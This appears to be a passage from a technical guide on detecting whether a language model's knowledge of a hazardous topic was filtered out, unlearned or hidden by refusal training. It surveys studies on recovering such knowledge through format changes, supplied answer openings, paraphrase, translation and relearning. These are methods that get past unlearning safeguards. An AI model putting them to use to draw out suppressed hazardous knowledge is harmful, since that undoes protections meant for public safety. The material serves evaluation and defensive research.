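If a model refuses questions on a whole topic regardless of difficulty, including questions about invented items, somebody has probably trained it to refuse. The refusals don't show that it knows anything about the topic. The model in *Unlearners Can Lie* that declined 63.4% of the biology questions had already undergone RMU, so it had little accessible knowledge to withhold. When asked a simple follow-up question, it kept refusing in only about 41% of those cases. A model that stops refusing may still make up an answer, so the evaluator has to check whether the new answer is correct.

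A developer who filters a topic out of the training data may well add refusal training too, since a refusal is safer for users than an invented answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of suppressed models and 75% of filtered models decline questions about a hazardous topic. A refusal would then raise the probability of suppression from 50% to only about 55%.

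## Asking the same fact in different formats

Chen and colleagues trained two image-reading models that declined free-text questions in much the same way, but only one could still pick many of the right answers from four options. Asking a question in one format can therefore reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in another. A model's accuracy can also differ between formats when nobody suppressed anything, because some formats are harder than others.

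### What each format demands

An evaluator could ask about Maren Oduya's birthplace in at least four ways:

| Format | What the model sees | What it has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "Where was Maren Oduya born?" and four lettered towns | Recognise Tallow Bay and give its letter | 25% |
| Cloze | The question, followed by one town at a time | Give Tallow Bay a higher score than the other three towns | 25% |
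| Open question | "Where was Maren Oduya born?" | Write an answer that names Tallow Bay | Near 0% |
| Sentence completion | "Maren Oduya was born in the town of" | Continue with "Tallow Bay" | Near 0% |

Suppose a model gives Tallow Bay a probability of 1% and each of the other three listed towns 0.2%. It passes the cloze test because it ranks Tallow Bay first, but it will almost never write the name in an open answer, because over 98% of the probability goes to answers that aren't listed. Multiple-choice and cloze tests therefore detect much fainter knowledge than open questions do.

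Multiple choice also requires the model to compare the options and match one to a letter, though the options may contain clues. Sentence completion doesn't require the model to compose a sentence, which matters for some unlearned models.

### Twelve unlearning methods in two formats

Fan and colleagues applied their twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP in two formats. The first was multiple choice, scored by the number of correct letters. In the second, the models wrote free answers after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt that showed the expected style, and an automatic check scored whether each answer entailed the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is that Oduya was born in Tallow Bay, "a fishing port called Tallow Bay" entails it, but "somewhere on the coast" does not.

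On one question from Fan and colleagues, the RMU and NPO versions both chose option D, which was wrong but looks like an ordinary mistake. When they had to write the answer, they produced nonsense.

The three families of methods gave different results:

- The five methods that lower the probability of the original answer generally had the lowest scores in both formats.
- The four methods that scramble internal activity could match them on multiple choice but not on open answers. RMU scored 27% and NPO 28% on multiple choice, yet their open-answer scores were far apart.
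- The three methods that train a substitute answer left multiple-choice scores higher than the other families did, while their open-answer scores varied widely.

Multiple choice can therefore mislead in both directions. It makes IDK-AP look as if it had removed little, although, as noted earlier, the model rarely writes a correct answer. It can also make a model look more forgetful than it is, as a second experiment suggests. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and added tests of general ability:

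| Test | Format | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP | Open answers, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | Multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Written solution | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Written answer | 14% | 45% |

The two WMDP rows use different scales, because guessing gives an expected score of 25% on multiple choice and almost nothing on open questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its multiple-choice score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 32% corresponds to knowing about 9% of the answers, and 36% to about 15%. Clues in the options would make the true shares even lower. But the open-answer scores are 0.34 and 0.28, so both models appear to produce far more correct answers than their multiple-choice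 scores imply.

Some of this difference may come from the scoring. An automatic check can accept a vague answer that mostly repeats the question, and nobody has published how a model that never learned the facts would score on it. On TOFU, such models still scored some points for word overlap. Entailment is a stricter standard, but a score of 0.34 is hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

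The result is clearer on the general tests, where the NPO model solved none of the arithmetic problems that required a written answer. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice controls would conclude that it had kept nearly as much general ability as the RMU model.

Multiple choice can also exaggerate general damage. One method in the study, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. After this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not score clearly better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, than it did after the methods that lower the answer's probability, but its arithmetic and instruction-following stayed close to the original model's.

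Low scores in both formats still don't show that the knowledge is gone. When Fan and colleagues trained the NPO version of Qwen on MNLI, a set of exercises about whether one sentence follows from another, its WMDP score rose from 36% to 70%, even though the exercises contain no virology. The RMU version's score rose only to 35%, and it stayed at 32% after training on arithmetic. In the earlier arithmetic experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, the RMU model recovered more than the NPO model, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the unlearning method.

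### Supplying the start of the answer

Unlearning can stop a model from producing the sentence that leads to a name without removing the name itself. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using the TOFU dataset of invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget ten of these authors, then asked for each one's full name, giving details such as the place and date of birth. As unlearning continued, the model gave fewer of the names and eventually none.

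They then added the opening words of the expected answer, which repeated the details in the question and stopped just before the name. Even late in unlearning, the model gave the exact full name at a rate of about 0.9, or about nine of the ten authors in the forget set.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that unlearning had suppressed the sentence pattern more than the name. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

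p(answer) = p(opening) × p(name | opening)

Training can make an answer rare by lowering the probability of its sentence pattern or of the name that fills it. The answers in TOFU use nearly the same opening for every author, so each training example makes that opening less likely, while each name appears in only a few examples. Yoon and colleagues divided the model's average loss on the words of the pattern by its average loss on the name. This ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the pattern was becoming unlikely faster than the name.

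Suppose, with invented figures, that an unlearned model gives the ordinary opening words of an answer a probability of 0.01%, and gives the correct name 80% once those words are in place. A model that never learned the fact gives the opening 50% and the name 0.02%. Both models give the full answer a probability of about 0.01%, so they will almost never produce it. But if the opening is supplied, the unlearned model will usually complete it with the correct name, while the never-learned model will usually make one up. An evaluator can measure the two parts separately if a service reports the probability of text that the user supplies.

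A retraining experiment supports the same conclusion. In one comparison, 23 steps of training on questions asking for other authors' names brought back 80% of the forgotten names, while the same amount of training on other facts about the forgotten authors brought back none. The name questions contained no information about the forgotten authors, but they restored the sentence pattern.

A model that never learned a name would probably very rarely complete the sentence correctly. Yoon and colleagues did not run the obvious check of giving the openings to their reference model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors. However, that model had learned to answer name questions about the 190 other authors, so it presumably writes such openings itself when it answers. It gave none of the forgotten names, even after further training on name questions. A surname may be partly guessable from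 a birthplace, but the test required the exact full name.

The sign is easy to remove, though. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget set's questions in many forms before unlearning. The openings then recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning, and none after that. Forget sets made of ordinary scientific papers also lack a single answer pattern, so the effect may be weaker on WMDP than on TOFU.

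The effect of supplying a reply's first words should also depend on the unlearning method. IDK training teaches the model a new way to begin a reply, so supplying a different beginning might well bypass it. RMU disturbs the model's processing whenever the topic comes up, even when someone else writes the first words, so a supplied opening would probably do little. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports this test for one unlearned model, without naming the unlearning method.

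### The same gap without suppression

Even a large gap between formats can have a cause other than suppression. The table below shows scores on O'Brien and colleagues' 868 guess-resistant multiple-choice questions and 1,076 cloze questions. Some of the scores appeared earlier, but here the difference between formats matters more than either score.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | Gap in points |
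|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.6% | 46.3% | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 52.4% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 58.3% | 42.9% | 15.4 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 61.4% | 49.8% | 11.6 |
| Unfiltered model | 43.0% | 36.3% | 6.6 |
| Four filtered models | 34.0% to 36.8% | 24.4% to 26.8% | 7.2 to 11.6 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 0.4 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 3.0 |
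| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | −1.1 |

The filtered models scored above chance on multiple choice but at about chance on cloze questions. An evaluator might mistake this gap for a sign of hidden knowledge, though clues in the options probably explain most of it. A gap is also normal in models that know the subject. All eleven models without circuit breaking, including two variants that the table omits, scored at least 6.6 points higher on multiple choice than on cloze questions.

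Filtering lowered the cloze score more than the multiple-choice score, and circuit breaking did the reverse. The strong filter cut multiple choice by 7.6 points and cloze by 11.9, while circuit breaking cut multiple choice by 13.5 points and cloze by about 7. Filtering seems to remove facts but leave the skill of comparing options, which circuit breaking seems to damage while leaving more of the facts. Circuit breaking may lower multiple-choice scores more because four options full of technical terms trigger its scrambling more strongly than a question with a single short answer.

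The cloze score shows only a slight trace of the knowledge that survived circuit breaking. The model ranked the right answer first on 313 questions, whereas guessing would average 269 and score that high only about once in a thousand attempts. But the weakly filtered model got 288, and a difference of 25 questions between two models could easily be luck. Adding adversarial training to circuit breaking removed even this trace.

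The two formats also use different sets of questions, which may account for part of every gap. An evaluator should ask the same questions in both formats.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models by searching for small changes to their internal activity that would make them answer correctly. The attack raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. The researchers suspect that it strengthened general tricks for choosing among options. An improvement confined to multiple choice is therefore poor evidence of recovered knowledge.

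### Which gaps count

A model that recognises answers better than it produces them shows the usual pattern, and the raw gap says little. An ignorant model might choose 34% of the right options and write 2% of the right answers, a gap of 32 points with no knowledge behind it. The evaluator should first remove what an ignorant model would score:

adjusted score = (score − ignorant score) ÷ (100% − ignorant score)

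The adjusted score estimates how many answers the model recognises without relying on luck or clues. The evaluator then subtracts the open-answer score, does the same for a control topic, and compares the two gaps. In this invented example, an ignorant model would score 34% on the multiple-choice questions for either topic:

| Model and topic | Multiple choice | Adjusted | Open answers | Gap in points |
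|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model, beekeeping | 55% | 32% | 10% | 22 |
| Suspect model, cheese-making | 70% | 55% | 60% | −5 |
| Never-learned model, beekeeping | 34% | 0% | 2% | −2 |

The suspect model's gap on beekeeping is about 27 points larger than its gap on the control topic. If the never-learned model did equally well on cheese-making, its difference would be about 3 points. With 200 questions for each score, chance alone gives this difference a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the evaluator should look for a difference of at least 17 points. The threshold should be higher if the ignorant score is a rough estimate.

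Half-learned facts can also cause false alarms, because a model that read very little about beekeeping may recognise answers that it can't produce. The control questions should therefore include obscure ones on which the model also scores about 55% in multiple choice. If it can write many of those answers but hardly any about beekeeping, thin knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. The controls must use both formats, or an evaluator could mistake general damage, like that in the NPO version of Qwen, for suppression of one topic.

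A missing gap, or one in the opposite direction, is more unusual and suggests that something prevents the model from using the answer options on that topic. In tests the size of O'Brien and colleagues', the gap on the topic should be at least 6 points smaller than the gap on the controls before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Their cloze tests covered no control topics, so the filtered models have to serve as the comparison. The circuit-broken model's gap of 0.4 points is 6.8 to 11.2 points smaller than the filtered models' gaps, which meets the 6-point threshold. With adversarial training, the difference is 4.2 to 8.6 points, which meets the threshold against only some of the filtered models.

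This sign detects interference, which can be present without hiding any knowledge. For example, the strongly filtered model with circuit breaking has the most unusual gap in the table. The sign also works only when the answer options contain clues, because without clues a model that never learned the fact should score the same in both formats.

A correct answer that the model writes itself is much stronger evidence of knowledge than a correct multiple-choice answer. If a thousand town names are equally plausible birthplaces for Oduya, a model that never learned the birthplace will write the right one 0.1% of the time. If a suppressed model writes it 20% of the time after a suitable opening, it is 200 times as likely to give the correct answer. On a fair four-option question, a model that never learned the fact is right 25% of the time, so a suppressed model that is right half the time is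 only twice as likely to choose correctly. Seven or eight correct choices would provide about as much evidence as one correct name, and any wrong choices would weaken that evidence.

This advantage depends on the answer being hard to guess. A correct answer is much weaker evidence if it is a yes or no, a famous city, or a term from the question. A correct name also shows only that the model knows the fact. The evidence of suppression is that the model fails to give the name when asked plainly, so the evaluator should also supply sentence openings for control facts. Openings should help little with those facts, because a model normally states a name it knows without that help.

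## Changing the wording and the language

In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, unlearning suppressed a familiar sentence pattern more than the name that completed it. The effect of unlearning may also depend on the question's wording, script or language. If a model can't give Maren Oduya's birthplace when asked in English but answers Tallow Bay when asked in Spanish, it has learned the fact. It is less clear whether anyone suppressed the fact, because ordinary models can also recall many facts in one language but not in another.

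### Why forgetting can depend on surface cues

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where was Maren Oduya born?" only in that English wording. Unlearning adjusts the model until it stops answering "Tallow Bay". The adjustment could break the link between the woman and the town, or just change how the model responds to those particular words. Both lower the forget loss equally, because the loss covers no other version of the question. The narrower change probably gives a lower total loss, since it is less likely to disturb the model's answers on the retain set.

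Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, call this problem "form-dependent bias". They tested it on facts about well-known people that models had learned in ordinary training, so their results don't depend on brief training on invented authors. Training a model to refuse questions about these people cut the probability of the correct answers by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5% on multiple-choice questions.

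Unlearning can also be specific to the words of the answer. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught models seven facts about each of 40 invented people in five languages, then applied gradient ascent or GradDiff in English only. Qwen2-7B then almost always answered in Chinese when asked questions in English, German, Korean or Russian. Llama-3.1-8B, taught in a different set of languages, tended to answer English questions in Spanish. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text, rarely switched languages.

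Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training made the English words of the answer unlikely, and that models that knew other languages well could satisfy the training by using equivalent words from another language. The switching almost disappeared when the researchers made the models unlearn the facts in all five languages, which supports this explanation.

The switch also made the standard scoring misleading, because that scoring compares the model's words with the expected answer. Qwen2 scored zero on the English questions about the forgotten people, but when ChatGPT compared the meanings, it judged 43% of the answers correct. This is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than it looks, because some of the facts were easy to guess, such as a person's gender or which of three religions they followed, and random guessing would get about 20% right. The published scores are also consistent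 with a forget set of only 14 questions, so the difference between 43% and guessing may be only three answers.

An answer in the wrong language could still be a sign of suppression, but interpreting it requires controls. Qwen2 also switched to Chinese when asked about people it was supposed to remember, so the switch didn't show whom the training had targeted. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) describes unintended switches in ordinary models too, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, ranging from single words to whole replies.

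### A test in 174 languages and scripts

The largest study of the problem is *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, published in September 2026 by Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues. They translated questions about TOFU's invented authors, along with other test material, into 174 combinations of language and script. They also prepared 25 kinds of English paraphrase, including a control that leaves the wording unchanged.

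The team made 103 fine-tuned versions of three small models, Tiny Aya Global, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Of these versions, 81 learned the facts in one language and the rest in three to six. Each has its own never-trained reference model. The team then produced 287 unlearned models using RMU, GradDiff and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO without the comparison to the original model.

To measure what remained, Skow and colleagues took the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, and calculated

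R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_finetuned − p_reference)

R is the share of the learned access that survives unlearning. It is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model matches the reference model. Suppose that when the question is in Spanish, the fine-tuned model gives "Tallow Bay" a probability of 0.60, the reference model 0.10, and the unlearned model 0.28. Then R = (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.36, so unlearning removed 64% of the access. We subtract the reference model's 0.10 because it comes from plausible guessing and would otherwise count as memory.

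The table shows the share removed, averaged over models that had learned and unlearned the facts in the same single language. The last column shows how much access was left in the language where unlearning worked worst.

| Method | Same language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
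| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |

The first column is close to 100% because the team stopped each run once it had removed at least 95% of the access in the language of unlearning. This makes the other columns easier to compare, since no method looks better simply because it had more training.

RMU transferred worst, removing only 63.5% of the access when both question and answer were in another language. It reached 90% removal in just 18% of the other languages. The language with the most access left was often a major one. It was Russian for 27 of the 70 RMU models in this comparison and English for ten.

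Translating only the question made much less difference, which suggests that much of the suppression acts on the words of the answer, as it seemed to in Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

A test on Hindi suggests the opposite. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, with answers in the usual Devanagari script. For one question about an author's genre, unlearning reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari. The answer was the same, so the suppression must have depended on the script of the question.

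The effect held over 16 runs with two models, in which the team compared questions in the script used for unlearning with questions in the other script. Using the same script lowered the log-probability of the answer by a further 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU, or factors of about 400 and 4,000 in probability. It is unclear why changing the script matters so much more than translating the question. The Hindi runs used a fixed 100 training updates instead of the usual stopping rule, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

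Smaller studies also find that forgetting transfers poorly between languages. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught Aya-Expanse 8B about the TOFU authors in ten languages, then made it forget two of those authors in one language at a time. The forgetting stayed mostly in that language, whether they used GradDiff, a variant of it, or NPO. Of the factors they compared, grammatical similarity best predicted which other languages the forgetting spread to.

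Lizzo and Heck (2026) report in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* that most unlearning methods failed when tested in a language other than the one used for unlearning. But most also failed by the same standard when unlearning and testing were both in English, so their failure in other languages is less informative. The more useful finding is that forgetting spread to other languages better in Llama 4 than in Llama 3. Suppressed knowledge may therefore resurface in another language less often in current leading models than in the small ones researchers usually test.

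### Answers less likely than ignorance would make them

GradDiff's 110.5% means that, on average, it made correct answers in other languages less probable than they are for a model that had never seen those answers. With the figures from the earlier example, the probability of "Tallow Bay" would fall to 0.60 − 1.105 × 0.50 ≈ 0.05, half of what the reference model gives it.

This overshoot is itself a sign of suppression. A model that never learned where Oduya was born still gives "Tallow Bay" some probability because it sounds like a town, and it should give other plausible towns about as much. Making the right town less likely than the others takes training that involved the right answer. A score below chance is evidence for the same reason, but probabilities can reveal suppression that is too weak to change which option the model picks.

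The overshoot could also have happened because GradDiff damaged the model's ability to write in a language, which would make every answer in that language less likely, including the correct one. We can't tell the two explanations apart from Skow and colleagues' averages. Results for individual languages also varied widely around those averages. GradDiff left about a quarter of the access in the worst language but overshot in others.

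An evaluator who can see answer probabilities could distinguish general damage from training against the right answer by comparing the probability of "Tallow Bay" with those of nine equally plausible towns. General damage should lower all ten, while training against the right answer should mainly lower the probability of "Tallow Bay". This comparison also needs no reference model. Over several hundred such questions, a model that never learned the facts should rank the right answer last about 10% of the time, so a rate of 30% would be hard to explain by ignorance.

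The ten answers have to be equally plausible. If the evaluator picks famous towns as the alternatives, an obscure right answer will rank last even if the model has unlearned nothing.

### Rewording within one language

Skow and colleagues ranked kinds of English paraphrase by how likely each made the correct answer, comparing two kinds at a time on the questions they had in common. After unlearning with SimNPO, paraphrases that changed a modal verb (a word such as "can" or "might") came first, winning 67.6% of their comparisons. But they had won 77.7% before unlearning, so unlearning reduced their lead. They probably came first because they already made the correct answer more likely than other kinds did.

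The changes in the win rates are more informative than the ranking. The win rate rose from 37.3% to 44.2% for questions that spread the same information differently across clauses or sentences, and fell from 53.0% to 45.7% for questions that replaced a word with a synonym in context. Unlearning may therefore carry over more easily to a question with a few new words than to one with a new structure. The evidence is weak, because some kinds of paraphrase had only 12 questions in common.

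Jang and colleagues found that rewording hazardous-biology questions generally restored little of the score lost to unlearning, although one other change to the prompt restored much of it for ELM.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when no knowledge has been suppressed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measures this effect by asking each multiple-choice question once in its original form and once as a paraphrase. An evaluator can do the same for the suspect topic and for matched controls. If rewording raises the score on beekeeping, the suspect topic, by 20 points but raises the score on equally hard questions about cheese-making by only two, general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain the beekeeping gain. Using several paraphrases of each question is better than using one, but the evaluator should average the results,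 because counting a question as known if any of ten wordings produces the right answer would count lucky guesses as knowledge.

### Models learn unevenly across languages

The innocent explanation for a difference between languages is that the model never learned the facts equally well in both. Skow and colleagues' models show how large this effect can be before any unlearning:

| Language of the test | Average gain in probability of the correct answer |
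|---|---|
| The language in which the model learned the facts | 0.82 |
| Question in another language, answer in the original one | 0.47 |
| Question and answer both in another language | 0.09 |

The last figure is low partly because the average includes many languages that small models barely know. But the gain was modest even in the languages that benefited most: 0.30 in Danish for Tiny Aya, 0.27 in Spanish for Qwen and 0.22 in English for Llama. A small model that learned about Oduya only from Spanish text could therefore easily fail in English, and an evaluator might mistake the failure for English-only unlearning.

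The failure can even look like deliberate withholding. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in English. The model then scored 93 out of 100 on questions in English, but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. When they asked in German and told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could retrieve many of the facts from German questions but couldn't express them in German. The instruction recovered knowledge that nobody had suppressed.

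A change of language can expose suppression only if the developer missed a language in which the model knows the facts well. In the same experiments, Xiang and colleagues trained models to prefer admitting ignorance to giving the correct answer. When they did this in English, the score on facts taught in English fell from 93 to 3. Translating the questions would have revealed little, because the model could hardly answer in the other languages even before this training. When they did it in German, the English score fell only to 76.

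Forgetting sometimes spreads further than this suggests. When the model had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English cut its Turkish score from 99 to 44, even though it had scored only 11 in English. So an evaluator can't assume that unlearning only in English left every other language unaffected.

Much larger models have gaps too. In an example from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a question correctly in Hindi but often got it wrong in Hebrew. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested models on regional facts in both the regional language and English. When a leading model got a question right in only one of the two, it was the regional language 61% to 73% of the time. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the range was 36% to 61%.

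It is not unusual for a model to fail on a question in English and answer it correctly in another language when the fact concerns a region where people speak that language. The same pattern would be more surprising for a subject whose literature is mostly in English.

### Filters that miss other languages

Data filtering can produce the same pattern. If a filter removes English documents about beekeeping but lets Spanish ones through, the model may answer in Spanish and fail in English. A developer who truthfully reports filtering the data would then appear to have suppressed the knowledge.

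A filter could easily miss documents in other languages. According to *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), the methods that developers use to select training data are still largely designed for English. The first stage of the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, for example, looks only for terms on a blocklist. It might catch a Spanish paper by its Latin species names and abbreviations, but a Russian or Chinese paper could contain hardly any of the listed terms. The team trained its models mainly on English text, so the gap probably mattered little, but it would matter more for a company that trains on dozens of languages.

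*ICCU* (2026) tested a classifier that blocks users' questions about a forgotten topic. The classifier handled paraphrases well but did much worse when the questions were in other languages. A classifier that screens training documents might fail in the same way, although developers can avoid this by training it on several languages.

Some of the knowledge that gets through an English-only filter in other languages would probably still reach English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every Persian mention of certain people and things from a model's training data but left the English ones. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, so some of what it had learned in English was available in Persian, but most was not. If transfer works similarly in the other direction, a model trained with an English-only filter would answer a few questions in English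 and more in the unfiltered languages, and changes in a question's wording would cause it no particular trouble.

### Comparing languages in practice

The evaluator should decide in advance which result would be suspicious. For a topic documented mainly in English, an ordinary model should usually do best in English. The evaluator can ask the same questions in English and Spanish, then look only at the questions the model answers correctly in exactly one language.

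Suppose there are 60 such questions about beekeeping and 60 about cheese-making. The model gets 54 of the beekeeping questions (90%) right only in Spanish, compared with 24 of the cheese-making ones (40%). The difference is 50 points, and the standard deviation from chance alone is only about 9 points, so something else has affected the model's English answers about beekeeping. Poor translation can't be the reason, since it would lower the Spanish score.

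That result still fits both English-only unlearning and an English-only filter. Two further tests, both in English, could help to distinguish them:

- **Rewording:** A filter acts on documents before training, so it shouldn't make the model sensitive to how an evaluator phrases a question. If new wordings help much more with beekeeping than with cheese-making, unlearning is more likely.
- **Overshoot:** A filter can remove knowledge of the right answer, but it shouldn't make that answer less likely than equally plausible wrong ones. Unlearning can.

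Nobody seems to have run these tests on a model whose training data was filtered only in English, so their false-alarm rates are unknown. If the filter missed a few traces of the topic, the model might be unusually sensitive to wording because it would have learned some facts only weakly.

If the model fails in every language and every wording, the evaluator learns less. One reason is that a developer can unlearn a topic in several languages. Skow and colleagues did this with models that had learned the facts in six, and had a language model grade the written answers:

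| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully revealed a forgotten fact | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% |
| Best set of three | 20% | 13% |
| All six | 14% | 17% |

Using all six languages closed most of the gaps but produced more than five times as much gibberish, so a developer who removes one sign may strengthen another. The team's method for choosing three of the six left 8% to 27% less access in the remaining languages than an average choice did.

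Other methods are designed to make forgetting spread. *μ²-Bench* (2026) found that LingTea, a method built for multilingual unlearning, beat its strongest competitor by an average of 15 points in the languages used for unlearning and 28 in the languages left out. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that its models, which generate text by filling in masked words, gave almost none of the forgotten TOFU answers even when the questions were paraphrased. A model treated this way would pass a simple rewording test.

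## Mapping what the model knows around the missing topic

Unlearning a topic in many languages closes most of the gaps between those languages, but the developer still has to decide where the topic ends. Beekeeping overlaps with wild bees, flowers, wax and honey prices, and a model can lose some knowledge of these along with beekeeping. An evaluator can ask about the missing facts, then about facts less and less related to them, and plot how accuracy changes. The three methods should produce curves of different shapes because filtering removes documents, unlearning changes the model's internal activity, and refusal training changes how the model responds to requests.

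Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define such a curve for unlearned models:

ripple effect at distance x: average of (original model's accuracy − unlearned model's accuracy) over subjects at distance x

An outside evaluator doesn't have the original model, so they have to use the average score of several comparable models. This makes the curve less exact, because comparable models also differ from one another.

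### Measuring distance

For filtering, the most useful measure of a fact's distance from the topic is how often the two appear in the same documents. The evaluator can search a public collection of web text for documents that mention the fact and count how many also mention beekeeping. If nine in ten do, the fact is close to the topic, regardless of its subject.

For refusal training and word-list filters, shared terms matter more, so a question's distance from the topic depends on how many of the topic's technical words it contains. By this measure, an arithmetic question about the price of six bee smokers is very close to beekeeping, although answering it requires no knowledge of bees.

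The evaluator can use an encyclopedia to measure how close other topics are in meaning to the missing one, either by counting the links between two articles or by ranking articles by similarity. Rinberg and colleagues used a program to convert each Wikipedia article into a list of numbers, then ranked the articles by how closely their lists matched the target article's. For the influenza B virus, the first ten or so articles include other influenza viruses. Rhinovirus ranks between about 50th and 100th, herd immunity between 250th and 500th, and later articles are unrelated.

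Ranks aren't comparable across subjects. The 400th article may still be relevant to influenza, while the 50th may already be off the subject for the Hadza people of Tanzania. Words with two meanings also bring in unrelated articles. For example, the nearest neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange include an album and a colour.

Unlearning spreads between texts that the model represents similarly, and closeness in meaning is probably the best available proxy for that similarity. But a model may also represent two questions similarly because they have the same form. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests for damage from unlearning with questions that reuse sentence structures and phrases from the forget set. This seems sensible, because unlearning suppressed a sentence pattern more than the names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

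### The shape each history should leave

Suppose a fact appears in n documents, and a share s of them also discuss beekeeping. A filter that removes every document about beekeeping leaves

documents left: n × (1 − s)

If filtering removes 90% of the documents that contain a fact, one found in 1,000 documents still has about 100 left and the model will probably learn it, while one found in five has half a document left on average and the model probably won't. A filtered model's accuracy should therefore recover gradually with distance from the filtered topic, and more slowly for obscure facts than for well-known ones.

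Unlearning can remove a fact even if many documents repeat it, although such facts may be harder to remove. It should also damage knowledge that the model represents similarly to the forget set, except where the retain set protects that knowledge. If the retain set covers the neighbouring subjects well, accuracy should rise sharply just outside the topic. Otherwise, accuracy may fall sharply on some neighbouring subjects and hardly change on others that are equally close to the topic.

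A model with refusal training should decline questions that contain the topic's vocabulary and answer the rest normally. Its accuracy should therefore form a step when plotted against the terms each question shares with the topic. The step may blur into a slope that looks like filtering if the plot uses distance in meaning instead, so the evaluator should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

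The accuracies in this example are invented. They come from open questions, 200 on each subject.

| Subject | Comparable models | Filtered model | Unlearned model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 70% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Wild bees | 72% | 40% | 58% | 36% |
| Other insects | 74% | 66% | 63% | 73% |
| Diesel engines | 75% | 75% | 72% | 75% |

All three models fail on beekeeping. On wild bees, the unlearned model scores 18 points higher than the filtered one, while the standard deviation of that difference from chance alone would be only about 5 points.

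The filtered and refusing models score only four points apart on wild bees, but they fail on different kinds of questions. Suppose half the questions concern well-known facts and half concern obscure ones. Comparable models answer 80% of the well-known half and 64% of the obscure half correctly, while the filtered model gets 64% and 16%. Suppose also that half the questions contain beekeeping words such as "hive", regardless of how well known the fact is. The refusing model gets 2% of those right and 70% of the others.

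The unlearned model's 58% could mean that it is slightly worse on every kind of wild bee, or that it answers normally about most of them and fails completely on bumblebees. The evaluator can find out which is true by grouping the questions into narrow subjects.

### What filtering removes nearby

No published study seems to have compared these curves directly for filtered, unlearned and refusing models. The evidence comes from separate experiments that used different models and tests.

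Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, come closest to measuring the curve for filtering. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia after removing every article classified as biology (3.7% of the text). The filtered models were worse than an unfiltered model at predicting unseen articles on biology, and also on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They were better on subjects such as culture and history, because all of their training was on text other than biology.

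This is the expected slope, but it is measured in prediction error. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on a test like WMDP.

The slope is hard to see in the larger models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, which can answer questions. The team's control questions covered school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Filtering had only minor effects on tests of general ability, which included these control questions. The overall MMLU score was 44.9% without filtering, 44.8% with the weak filter and 43.2% with the strong one.

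The strong filter discarded about 34.5 million of the 410 million general documents. In a labelled test, more than half of the documents its blocklist flagged were harmless. School biology probably survived because so many other documents repeat it.

Filtering should have done more damage to the model's knowledge of obscure facts, including some unrelated to biology. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices, a programmer's question about making software harder to copy, and a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19.

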